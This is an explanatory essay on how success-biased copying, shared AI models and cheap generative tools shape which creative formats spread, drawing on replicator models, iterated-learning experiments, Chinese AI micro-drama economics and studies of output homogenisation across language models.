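Economists use "herding" in several senses. In the review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a herd begins at the point after which everyone makes the same choice. Creators don't herd in that sense, since people kept posting other things throughout the fruit craze.

An information cascade is harder to demonstrate or rule out. It requires creators to set aside their private beliefs because of others' choices, and a feed full of similar videos can't show whether they did. A researcher could ask creators to predict how several formats would perform, then show them what their rivals were making and see whether they abandoned their predictions. The creator who told the Beijing Evening News about reusing successful drama plots may not have had a contrary belief to set aside.

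Creators who chase view counts resemble the investors described in *Evolutionary Thinking in Microeconomic Models* (Bell, 2013), who copy people whose assets have risen in price. If enough investors do this, the price can stay above the asset's underlying value. This is herding in a looser sense, because nobody has to infer anything about other people's private information.

The 37 percent figure shouldn't be applied to a platform, because it depends on hunches of a particular quality and on people who choose once between two options. It also assumes that one person's choice doesn't affect what another earns, whereas creators compete for the same viewers and may earn less from a format as more of them copy it. For the same reason, the fragility of cascades applies only loosely, since a craze can end because viewers are tired of it, without anyone learning that another format was better all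 along.

The arguments about untried formats and unseen failures need fewer assumptions, so they apply to creators more directly. A creator who tests a new format takes the loss if it flops, but rivals can copy it if it succeeds. People who see only the hits can't work out the hit rate, whatever they believe or intend.

The strict model probably fits creators best in the first hours of a trend, when view counts are still low and their main evidence is a rival's decision to post. @brhealt's first fruit affair may be an example, if its maker had seen the strawberry video.

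## How success-biased copying changes a population of works

When thousands of creators copy existing works, the resulting mix depends on how they choose what to copy. In success-biased copying, which biologists call payoff-biased social learning, people copy whatever appears to have been most successful. In conformist copying, people are disproportionately likely to copy the majority. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, give the example that if 60 percent of a population has adopted a behaviour, a conformist will adopt it with a probability above 60 percent. In prestige-biased copying, people copy someone of high standing, whether or not the thing they copy earned that standing. For example, a creator might remake Ai Cinema's newest episode before it has any views.

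Conformist copying can complete a cascade once a format is in the majority, but it is unlikely to start one because it makes rare formats rarer. Suppose that one work in ten is a fruit drama, and that each creator looks at three works at random and makes whichever kind is more common among them. A creator will see two or more fruit dramas only 2.8 percent of the time, so the format's share of works will fall from 10 percent to 2.8 percent, and then to 0.2 percent, even if fruit dramas draw twice the audience of anything else.

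However, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) points out that conformists respond to how common something appears. A feed full of fruit dramas, like the one Instagram showed Riccio, can make a small format look like the majority.

### The replicator rule

Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how a successful type of organism spreads. In a version that proceeds in rounds, a format's share of all works changes like this:

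$$\text{next share}=\text{share}\times\frac{\text{payoff}}{\text{average payoff}}$$

The payoff is what a typical work in the format receives, for example in views. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, 2013) explains that the equation also fits culture if people choose whom to learn from in proportion to payoff. Suppose a platform has 10 fruit dramas with 2,000 views each and 90 other works with 1,000 each. The fruit dramas have 20,000 of the 110,000 views, or 18 percent. If creators copy works in proportion to views, 18 percent of the next round's works will be fruit dramas.

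| Round | Share of fruit dramas | Share if 5 percent of creators innovate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 17% |
| 2 | 31% | 28% |
| 3 | 47% | 42% |
| 4 | 64% | 56% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% |

In the middle column, the ratio of fruit dramas to other works doubles every round, from 1:9 at the start to 16:9 after four rounds. A smaller advantage has the same effect more slowly. If fruit dramas got only 10 percent more views than other works, they would need 24 rounds to make up more than half of all works.

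The creators who could see only hits also followed this rule. In one round, they raised format B, the better one, from 1 percent of works to 2.9 percent. If each new group saw only the previous group's hits, B would make up most works after five rounds. Copying visible hits can therefore eventually lead a crowd to the better format, provided that old hits drop out of view and the format doesn't disappear by chance while it is rare.

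The rule can't produce anything new, because a format with a share of zero stays at zero. The last column adds innovation. In each round, 5 percent of creators ignore what has paid and try formats that nobody else is using, which get the usual 1,000 views. Fruit dramas then level off at 90 percent. If a format pays *w* times as much as the others and a fraction *m* of creators innovate, its final share is

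$$\frac{w(1-m)-1}{w-1}$$

or zero if the result is negative. With double the payoff and 5 percent innovation, this gives 90 percent. If fruit dramas paid only 10 percent more than other works, the same amount of innovation would hold them to 45 percent, and 10 percent innovation would drive them out. A little experimentation therefore preserves a lot of variety when formats pay about the same, and much less when one is far ahead. It also supplies the next winner, since a format that pays better than fruit dramas can spread only once somebody has tried it.

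Actual payoffs change as more rivals enter and viewers lose interest. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) recommends replicator models for populations that mix people and AI, but warns that existing models do not capture well how much both people and AI systems vary. The example also assumes that innovators come up with different things, but they may not if they share the same habits or use the same model.

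### Drift towards attractors

Copies are rarely exact, and if people tend to make the same kinds of changes, those changes add up. Researchers study this through iterated learning, in which each person learns from the previous person's output and produces what the next person learns from.

Suppose that views don't affect what people copy. Each remake of a ghost story has a 10 percent chance of becoming a love story, and each remake of a love story has a 2 percent chance of becoming a ghost story. Whatever the starting mix, five works in six will eventually be love stories, because at that point the changes in the two directions balance. Xu and colleagues get the same kind of result by adding copying errors to the replicator equation and setting all payoffs equal.

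An attractor is a form towards which works drift when people copy and alter them many times. Xu and colleagues looked for attractors in colour naming by running 30 chains of 13 learners each. Each learner saw some colours labelled with invented words, then used those words to label all 330 colours in a standard set. Some of these answers became the next learner's examples. Although most chains began with words assigned to colours at random, the naming systems came to resemble those of 110 languages from non-industrial societies. Nobody chose whom to learn from, so the learners' shared ways of seeing and grouping colours must have produced the resemblance.

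Selection and drift are different processes. Copying biases make people more likely to pass on some works than others, whereas *Culture without copying or selection* describes "convergent transformation", in which people are more likely to alter works in some ways than in others. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, associate the emphasis on selection with a "Californian school" and the emphasis on transformation with a "Parisian school". Most researchers now accept that both are necessary, according to *What are cultural attractors?*

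A model by Manning and colleagues combines the two. Suppose that creators' habits favour videos of 20 seconds, while audiences reward videos of 60 seconds. If everyone also conforms to the average length they see, that average settles at

$$\frac{P\times 60+H\times 20}{P+H}$$

where *P* is the pull of payoffs and *H* the pull of habit. If the pulls are equal, videos end up at 40 seconds. If payoffs pull three times as hard, they end up at 50. The pull of payoffs is stronger when each creator looks at more videos, and when rewards fall off more sharply on either side of 60 seconds. The original length makes no difference to the result. Without payoffs, the crowd would settle at 20 seconds, because conformity alone doesn't protect a tradition from a shared habit.

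Works made with AI reflect the model's tendencies as well as the creator's. If Riccio is right about where the fruit dramas got their soft, rounded look, that look may be an attractor that comes from the model.

### Remix parties on Artbreeder

Artbreeder records the ancestry of every picture, whereas on TikTok outsiders can rarely tell which video a creator copied. Since April 2024 the site has held daily "remix parties", which begin with a single seed image. Users combine it, or any later entry, with other images and written prompts, and an AI model turns the combination into a new picture. Others can like that picture or remix it. The 130,882 images in Youngblood and colleagues' Artbreeder study, published in May 2026, came from 368 of these parties.

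To measure novelty, the researchers converted each image into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They then trained a statistical model on images from the odd-numbered parties and used it to estimate the probability of each image from the even-numbered parties. Less probable images received higher novelty scores, so a picture could count as novel because it was original or because it made no sense. To measure complexity, they used software to divide each picture into groups of similar pixels and counted the groups.

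Remixes resembled their parent images in novelty and complexity. When a parent was one standard deviation more novel than average, the remix was about 0.46 standard deviations more novel, and the figure for complexity was similar. An unusual prompt also raised novelty, by about 0.25 standard deviations. Combining more parents lowered novelty, perhaps because blending several images brings the result closer to the average. Because remixes inherit so much from their parents, users' choices of what to remix could gradually change the whole population.

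Those choices differed from what users liked. The table shows the change in likes and remixes when an image scored one standard deviation higher on each measure.

| Measure | Likes | Remixes |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +4% | −1% |
| Complexity | No clear effect | −7% |
| Difference from its parents | −1% | +4% |
| Time of submission (later) | −21% | −35% |

Complexity deterred remixers more than novelty did. Youngblood and colleagues suggest that simple pictures are easier to modify. They compare these pictures to drum breaks, which hip-hop producers often sample because a rhythm without a melody fits into many songs. If the same is true of video, the most copied format may be the easiest to adapt, even when viewers prefer something else.

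The evidence for a split between liking and remixing is weak. The model explained 43 percent of the variation in likes but only 9 percent in remixes, and the time of submission mattered far more than anything about the picture. The party instructions were also to "keep some aspect of the original" while adding a twist, which may have steered users away from the strangest images. Users didn't consistently prefer familiar material either, since they were more likely to remix pictures that differed more from their parent images. The study did not test whether likes led to remixes, so it can't show how far users were copying success.

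Youngblood and colleagues also report that images became simpler, less novel and closer together as parties went on, and drifted towards common themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. Their estimates support only part of this. Later images were less novel and less complex, but only by about a hundredth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of time. The number of remixing steps from the seed had no clear effect on novelty, and complexity rose slightly with each step. If copying itself caused the simplification, complexity should have fallen with each step. The finding that images grew closer together refers to the distance between remixes and their parents, which did shrink with each step. The researchers identified the common themes by looking through a map of the images and did not measure how many images ended up in each. The themes are plausible attractors,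 but the study can't separate the effects of users' habits, the models and the site's customs.

### What models do when they copy themselves

Researchers can isolate a model's habits by letting it rework its own output without human input. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a text written by a person, passed the result to a fresh copy of the model, and continued for 50 steps. They tested six models, all now old, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it.

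They located attractors by fitting a straight line that predicts a property of the last text from the same property of the first. Suppose the property is reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling, and the line is

$$\text{final difficulty}=8+0.2\times\text{initial difficulty}$$

A text that starts at 5 years ends at 9, and one that starts at 15 ends at 11. The attractor is at 10, the only value the line leaves unchanged. Its strength is 1 minus the slope, or 0.8. A strength of 1 would mean that every text ended at the same value.

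Attraction was weakest when the models rephrased text and strongest when they continued it. Rude language disappeared quickly, while some models made texts longer and others made them shorter. If video tools behave similarly, a creator who asks only to replace a strawberry with a blueberry will stay closer to the original than one who asks for a new story inspired by it, whose video will reflect more of the model's tendencies.

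With pictures, the original subject can disappear altogether. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025), one model drew a picture from a text, another described the picture, and the first drew the next picture from that description. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room. After 100 rounds, the 700 runs fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. The number depends on the grouping method, and analysing each randomness setting separately gave up to 20 groups. More randomness did not lead to different motifs. Hintze told Scimex that the motifs largely reflect what people photograph, since the models learned from millions of such images. In longer runs, the pictures sometimes kept one motif for hundreds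 of rounds and then suddenly switched to another.

Models may also be poor at supplying the innovation that maintains variety in the replicator rule. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked language models to alter a small computer program 300 times in a row, and kept every valid change whether or not it improved the program. In 87 percent of the runs, more than 93 percent of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. Most of the variation came from swapping details, such as left for right. Conventional software that replaced parts of the program at random did not converge in this way. A creator who relies on a model for new ideas may likewise get an old plot with a changed detail, such as a different fruit. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) found that repeatedly retraining a model on its own output also pushes it towards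 its existing tendencies, though more slowly if someone filters the output for quality.

### Adding someone who chooses

These chains have no audience. Each version leads to exactly one more, however dull it is, whereas on a platform most works inspire no copies and a few hits inspire many.

*Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks* (Marjieh, Anglada-Tort and colleagues, 2025) tested how choosing what to copy affects which melodies spread. In one condition, each singer heard a single five-note melody and sang it back for the next person. After ten rounds, the most common type of melody went up and down repeatedly, and independent listeners rated that type the least pleasant. In another condition, singers chose among five melodies before singing, and one of the most pleasant types grew from about 10 percent of melodies to about 30 percent.

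When the researchers replaced the singers' choices with random ones, the melodies became less pleasant. The same happened when people chose the melodies but random software changes replaced their singing. The singers' habits therefore also helped produce melodies that people liked, so drift towards an attractor isn't always a loss. A chain of models working alone can show what the models tend to produce, but not what will become common once people choose.

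Some experiments also let the models choose. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), writers in a five-by-five grid each picked a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. All the stories descended from one about a man named John whose cat was playing with his lost key. When the AI model GPT-4o filled every place, the stories were the most varied at first but grew more alike over 25 rounds, with words such as "celestial" persisting. In a grid that mixed people and GPT-4o, variety increased and ended higher than in any other grid. People tended to keep John and his keys, while GPT-4o added new material. The result is only suggestive because the number of contributions implies one grid of each kind, and another run could turn out differently.

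A simulated audience doesn't guarantee variety either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) recreated Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by picking their favourites from sets of random variations. In the recreation, AI agents did the picking and also rated the results. Before starting a new picture, an agent saw a selection of earlier ones that included the top-rated and the most copied. The agents kept returning to the same pictures, and their collections filled with dozens of slight variations on a few forms, such as foxes and fishbones.

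Making a quarter of the agents' selection steps random raised a score for variety of meaning from 0.696 to 0.717, compared with 0.730 for the human collection. The pictures were no less recognisable at that level, but more randomness made them less so. Giving the agents 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.734, but 10 to 20 percent of those pictures were patterns that nobody could interpret.

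## How generative tools make copying cheap and fast

Creators who use AI can turn success-biased copying into a daily routine. Jiaru Tang, Xiaoting Yu, Patrik Wikström and Kylie Pappalardo did fieldwork on such creators in China between 2023 and 2025 and published their findings in *AI & Society*. *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), a summary from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes how these creators work.

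Creators who use generative AI start by finding viral videos and working out the formula behind them. They test ideas and turn the formula into standard prompts and templates. Then they mass-produce what works, post it through several accounts on different platforms, and quickly abandon formats that fail to attract attention. A typical creator could make more than 50 videos a week, and some reported earning between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month. A creator with both that output and those earnings would have made roughly 12 to 32 dollars per video on average, including the unsuccessful ones.

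In "pet dance motorcycle" videos, an animal performs a motorbike dance. *‘Side job, self-employed, high-paid’* (Tang and Wikström, 2024) reports that a TikTok search for the phrase brought up hundreds of these videos, all animated with the same AI template. Some accounts posted dozens a day, and many of the videos had tens of millions of views.

These creators generally hide their identities and working arrangements, so the researchers' access to them was unusual. One interviewee, Xiaonan, ran six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each. In a live-streamed tutorial on the method, he told over 1,000 viewers that he had earned more than US$5,500 from TikTok that July. He also sold classes, so he had a reason to make the work sound lucrative. Such fieldwork can describe how working creators operate, but not how many others tried the same thing and earned nothing.

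Having several accounts also lets creators reuse a popular video for different audiences. One interviewee described taking popular videos from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and posting them on TikTok with an AI translation. Creators often mute the original, add AI narration in languages such as French, Indonesian or Swedish, and run separate accounts for viewers in different countries. Tang and Wikström found that many of these videos drew hundreds of thousands of views or more, despite clunky dubbing and error-filled subtitles.

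### When a copy pays

Copying a format makes money on average if

$$\text{hit rate}\times\text{value of a hit}>\text{cost per video}$$

Suppose a hit earns $500 and every other video earns nothing. If each video costs $50 to make, a creator needs a hit rate above 10 percent to make a profit. If each costs $0.50, she only needs a rate above 0.1 percent. The table shows what she can expect from a $500 budget if 1 percent of videos become hits.

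| Cost per video | Break-even hit rate | Videos for $500 | Chance of at least one hit | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | 10 | 10% | $50 |
| $5 | 1% | 100 | 63% | $500 |
| $0.50 | 0.1% | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | $5,000 |

A careful creator will struggle to compete, because for the $50 she spends on one video, a rival can make 100 quick ones that together earn $500 on average. Her video would have to be guaranteed to be a hit to do as well. The extra care is worth the money only if it makes hits much bigger, or if the platform refuses to show or pay for the extra videos.

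Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, compare this strategy to opening a lock by trying every combination. They examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Germany, Spain and Poland in June 2025. Accounts that specialise in mass-producing AI content posted more than 80 percent of the TikTok results that contained AI imagery.

The $0.50 figure leaves out most of a creator's time. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a student in the Philippines, spent one to two hours on each of his clips about an animated kitten. In Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*, he said he earned $9,000 in his best month, more than a year's pay in the entry-level jobs he could expect. If such a job takes 2,000 hours a year, it pays less than $9 for two hours of work, so he could profit if about 2 percent of his clips were hits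 that earned $500 each. He credited much of that month's income to adding characters from "Italian brainrot", a set of AI-generated memes that were already popular.

The profits in the table also attract competitors. Suppose viewers have enough time to turn 1,000 videos a month into hits, however many are made, and those hits earn $500,000 in total. If each video costs $50, creators can make 10,000 a month before they lose money as a group. If each costs $0.50, they can make a million. At that point their hit rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent and they are no better off, but the platform carries 999,000 failed videos a month instead of 9,000.

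### Odd ideas and quick rivals

Low costs also let creators afford to try strange ideas. Suppose a creator wants to make a musical about tax inspectors and estimates that it has a one in 500 chance of becoming a hit and will earn $1 on average. She would expect to lose $49 at the old cost but gain 50 cents at the new one. Cheap production can therefore lead to the innovation that keeps a population of works varied.

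She would still do better to copy, since a copy with a 1 percent hit rate brings an average profit of $4.50. If she has time for only a limited number of videos, she would do better to make copies until competition pushes their hit rate below 0.2 percent, when the musical becomes more profitable on average. Creators rarely know these rates, so many may keep copying past that point.

Fast copying also reduces what the original producer earns from a hit. *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers* (Lv, Liu et al., 2026) quotes an industry figure saying that viewing of a new AI micro-drama usually peaks for one to two weeks. Feng Jun, a producer, says plagiarists need at least half a month to copy a live-action drama but only one or two days to copy an AI one. An AI copy can therefore share most of the peak, which a live-action copy would usually miss.

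Suppose the musical becomes a hit and earns its $500 evenly over ten days. If nine rivals copy it after two days and all ten producers share the remaining income equally, its inventor gets two days' income plus a tenth of the income from the other eight, or $140. Before making it, she could expect to earn only 28 cents on average, which is less than the video costs, so copying can remove the incentive to try an experiment even when cheap tools make it affordable.

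An inventor can keep more of her audience if viewers want her particular version. *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, an AI series about five modern soldiers who land in medieval China, has reached 1,000 episodes and more than 4 billion views since 22 August. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) reports that millions of people pre-ordered future seasons. Anyone can copy the premise, but a rival would find it harder to draw away viewers who are waiting to see what happens to these five soldiers.

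### Courses, prompts and templates

Newcomers can buy a formula instead of working one out themselves. Xiaonan, who started making AI content after an internet company laid him off, shared his most effective prompts, video headlines and hashtags for different platforms in a paid chat group. He and two partners also sold classes on making AI videos and other spam. Xiaonan told Tang and Wikström that many of his students were housewives, unemployed people and college students.

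Xiaonan said his method earned money from a "productivity gap", meaning that he produced far more than people who don't use AI. The gap narrows as more people learn the method, but by then the teacher has collected his fees. In the newsletter *The Robot Next Door*, Xiong mentions Chinese courses on AI media that cost up to 9,980 yuan, or nearly $1,500. Li Yizhou, a prominent seller of AI courses, reportedly earned 175 million yuan in three years. Xiong argues that the people making a lot of money in this market are those who sell the tools.

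Much of the teaching on how to earn money from AI content is free. *Monetizing Generative AI* (Niu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 377 YouTube videos in which 47 creators explained how to do it. The study identified ten recurring uses of the technology, along with unverifiable income claims, reuse of other people's work and fake engagement. It deliberately sampled English-language channels that specialised in the subject, so it can describe what these creators recommend but not how many viewers follow the advice.

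People who take the same course can make similar videos without having seen each other's work, or even the hit that inspired the formula. If a thousand students start from one of Xiaonan's prompts, they are all copying him, but a researcher comparing their public accounts might find no evidence of a connection.

### Micro-dramas at industrial scale

China's micro-dramas relied on formulas before AI took over much of their production. Platforms often sort projects by keywords such as "enemies to lovers" and "rags to riches", screenwriters said in MIT Technology Review's *How Chinese short dramas became AI content machines* (2026). "Reborn revenge", in which a wronged character comes back to life for another chance, is a popular recent type. Phoenix Zhu, a freelance screenwriter, described using "the same plot devices over and over again" to keep emotions high.

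In February 2026 ByteDance, which owns TikTok and Douyin, released the video model Seedance 2.0. It could generate increasingly polished footage for about 1 yuan (15 US cents) per second, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster*. Soon afterwards ByteDance's drama app, Hongguo, began withdrawing guaranteed funding from many small and midsize live-action projects, giving producers a second reason to switch to AI.

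These figures for a typical production come from an AI-generated digest that Caixin published with its article *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026).

| | Live action in 2025 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A week of preparation and 3–5 days of shooting | 3–7 days at larger companies |
| People | Nearly 40 | Fewer than 10, sometimes one |
| Cost in yuan | 300,000–400,000 | Under 100,000, sometimes under 20,000 |

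The lowest figure is plausible. At 1 yuan per second, 100 minutes of footage costs 6,000 yuan if every shot works the first time. Huang, who makes AI dramas in Shanghai, said in Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* that she usually generates a shot three to five times before she can use it, which would raise the cost to 18,000–30,000 yuan. Contract producers have cut their prices from 800–1,000 yuan a minute to 200 yuan. A 100-minute drama at that rate costs 20,000 yuan, which is close to the cost of the computing power.

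News reports often say that AI dramas cost a tenth as much as live action. In March, Caixin's *China's Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026) gave that figure and a production time of under five days. In April, Yang's *爱奇艺CEO龚宇：AI长片今秋或现爆款* (2026) quoted a forecast by the head of the streaming company iQiyi that costs would fall to a tenth or even a twentieth. By November, Xinhua was giving a tenth as the actual figure for premium AI dramas in the first quarter.

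How much AI saves depends heavily on the story. One person made the science-fiction series *Guixu* for about 200,000 yuan, and a comparable live-action production could have cost up to 100 times more. The live-action company Zhoutu can film a rural family quarrel for less than 50,000 yuan, and an AI version may cost at least as much. Zhoutu's founder, Wang Huan, told Sixth Tone that AI is better suited to scenes of two immortals arguing in the sky than to scenes of people arguing outside a village house.

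The China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, counted about 128,000 new micro-dramas in the first quarter of 2026, nearly four times the total for all of 2025. It classified over 95 percent as AI-generated. The national broadcasting regulator later counted about 550,000 in the first ten months, more than 94 percent of them AI-made.

The two sets of figures are inconsistent. Xu (2026), in *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year*, notes that the association put AI's share at only 64 percent in the second quarter. Even if every drama since June had used AI, AI's share over ten months would be about 83 percent. Xu suspects that the two bodies classify animated comic dramas differently, but could not find a published definition from either. The first-quarter figure of 95 percent may therefore depend partly on what the association counted as an AI drama. The rise in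 output is less doubtful, since both bodies report a very large increase.

Monthly output was about 20 times as high as in 2025, by the regulator's count. That increase roughly matches the break-even calculation if costs fell to between a tenth and a twentieth of their earlier level, although changes in funding and audience size also affected output. Hits became a smaller share of releases, according to a report by Beijing's netcasting association described in *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (Zhang, 2026). Huang Qiang, a vice president of the technology company Kunlun Tech, counted about 2,450 hits among the 490,000 dramas released by the end of September, or 0.5 percent.

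The analytics firm DataEye estimates that an AI drama needs 50 million views to cover its costs, and that only 1.3 percent get that many. AI dramas could still be profitable on average, because a few enormous hits could make up for many cheap failures. Sixth Tone's *Handmade* reports that during the 2026 Spring Festival season there were about 50 AI dramas for every live-action one, yet the live-action dramas together drew 25 times as many views. That is about 1,250 times as many views per drama.

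### Copies and experiments from the same studios

These counts don't show how many of the dramas are copies. At Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi, copying is built into the software. When an employee types "script", the system produces an outline within seconds from recent viral trends and popular dramas. After a team leader checks the outline, the system drafts dialogue and plans the shots. A separate model assesses the project on more than ten criteria, such as the strength of the cliffhanger. By June the studio was producing four or five dramas a day, Sixth Tone reports. Qidian plans to license the system to other studios, which could then compete with plots drawn from the same trends.

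The same studio also used AI to revive an unusual project, a fantasy about two traditional clay figurines from Wuxi. It had shelved the project because the original plan called for three years of work and 8 to 10 million yuan. With AI, the studio finished it in two months for about 1 million yuan. Low costs also let someone with no formal film training make the ambitious series *Guixu*.

In 2024 several makers of AI dramas told Sixth Tone that the technology would let them move beyond stories about domineering bosses and feuding rich families into mythology and science fiction. This shift adds variety at first. But if AI makes fantasy much cheaper to produce and barely lowers the cost of dramas about village quarrels, many producers will move towards fantasy together, whether or not they copy one another.

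Competition from AI has also made some live-action producers less adventurous. Zhoutu used to make as many as 200 dramas a month and now makes about 30. Few of these are expensive live-action dramas, and many are remakes of plots that have already succeeded.

### Explainer videos made by the dozen

Explainer videos made with Opus 5.5 and similar models also became faster to produce. The team of Zou and Xu, who described the wave of these videos, has made short videos for more than ten years. It used to spend five days on a five-minute science video with animated graphics. It can now make three to five a day if Zou checks each one, which is 15 to 25 times as many as before. If nobody checks the quality and the videos only have to look good, it can make 20 a day, or 100 times as many.

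These figures come from a single team, which may be unusually quick because its members already know how to plan a video. Platforms have published no data on the size of the wave, so Zou and Xu rely on their own observations and industry reports. Still, their experience suggests that checking a video can now take longer than making it. Chen Jie, a project director at Qidian, has the same problem. He used to review about 20 shots a week and now reviews dozens or even hundreds a day, and he told Sixth Tone that he was "almost numb to it". A producer who skips the checking avoids most of the remaining work and can therefore post more videos than a careful one.

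Zou and Xu expect cheap production to favour videos that serve a practical need over works that people watch for their own sake. They argue that anyone can make the first kind competently with AI, but that better tools won't increase the number of people who have something to say. They may underestimate how many people had something to say but couldn't afford to film it. The lead planner of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* was a 54-year-old who had only begun teaching himself AI video in March, and his team of six included a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker.

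## How shared AI models make works alike

Cheap tools let more people make stories and videos, but many of them use the same few models. ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025, according to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026). If a model usually answers a request the same way, thousands of people can produce similar works without copying anyone.

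### How a model comes to favour one idea

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is, drawing one at random according to those estimates, and repeating. Ideas that are common in its training data tend to come up often. Suppose that a model's metaphors for time use a river half the time, a thief a quarter of the time and a weaver a quarter of the time. If the ideas have shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that two users who ask separately get the same idea is

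$$p_1^2+p_2^2+p_3^2+\dots$$

The chance of a match in this case is 37.5 percent. If further training favours ideas that were already common, so that each idea's new share is proportional to the square of its old share, the river's share rises to two-thirds and the other two fall to a sixth each. The chance of a match then rises to 50 percent.

Developers train chatbots in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a huge collection. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests with suitable answers, and preference training uses judgements about which of several answers is better. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for the stage at which answers become alike. They gave four open models 100 open-ended requests after each of the later stages and collected 50 answers to each request. After instruction tuning, the average similarity was already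 above 0.7 for most requests. Preference training raised it only modestly.

The ideas that models repeat most seem to come from pretraining. Fortier and colleagues gave the opening words of a metaphor about time to a small model that had only been pretrained. It compared time to various things, including rubber bands and worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, 87 percent of its metaphors compared time to a river. In another test, they added a comparison of time to a sandwich to the instruction-tuning examples. The model still wrote about rivers, and changing that took five to seven repeats of an implausible metaphor like this one.

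These tests covered five metaphor topics, so they may not describe how a commercial video model behaves. Post-training also affects how varied a model's outputs are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models from the Olmo 3 family and found that the same training method could preserve more or less variety depending on the data.

### Early experiments with writers

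In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which some writers received story ideas from AI. According to Patel and colleagues' summary, judges found these writers' stories more creative and better written than those of people who worked alone, but the stories were also more alike. The three producers who all ended up making fruit dramas also achieved higher quality but less variety.

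Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, asked 379 people to write a short essay or story. Some wrote alone, some had ChatGPT polish their text, and some began with a ChatGPT draft that they could revise. The texts varied less from writer to writer when ChatGPT wrote the first draft. The study's software prompted ChatGPT with little more than the assigned topic, and there were only six topics, so many people probably started from similar drafts.

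Participants chose between writing alone and using AI after seeing what each option paid, so those who took an AI draft may have differed from those who didn't. On average, they would give up $0.85 of a $3 payment to get a draft. A writer has little reason to refuse one, because it saves her time and the loss of variety mostly affects readers.

Adding more works may not make up for the lost variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), an overview of research on variety in model outputs, reports that each new essay adds less variety as a collection grows, and that this decline is faster for model-written essays than for human-written ones.

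### Likeness within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, with each model answering each request 50 times. Among the 25 models examined most closely, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

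High scores like these are partly unavoidable because two answers to the same request share a subject, and usually a format, even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tested how much this affects the scores by reanalysing answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them.

| Pairs of answers | Share with a similarity above 0.8 |
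|---|---|
| To unrelated requests | 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 20–32% |
| To the same request, from the same model | 61% |

The last figure comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of a setting meant to make answers more varied. They offered unrelated requests as a rough guide to the scale. Against the stricter comparison, answers from one model still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often. Some of the likeness is therefore real, but much less than the first row suggests.

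The two teams also disagree about metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues reported two groups of metaphors, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the answers from Jiang's team, and found rivers in 90 percent and weaving in only 3 percent. They also collected 750 answers from 15 models, most of them newer. Of the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85 percent used a river, so two drawn at random would both use a river about 72 percent of the time. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

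People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might be just as concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from paid participants online, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

### How stories by people compare

Older stories avoid that problem. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) used stories from a Reddit forum where people write from a shared prompt. It paired stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the writers had little chance to influence one another. Ten models then wrote stories from the same 44 prompts. Judges read a reference story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative.

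When one model wrote the reference story, human judges chose another model's story over a person's as the closer match 91 percent of the time. When a person wrote the reference, judges still chose a model's story over another person's in 73 percent of judgements, although this rests on only 11 comparisons. In an automated test of all ten models, the other person's story was the closer match to a human reference only 31 percent of the time. The models seem to write something close to the average human story, which resembles many individual stories more than those stories resemble one another.

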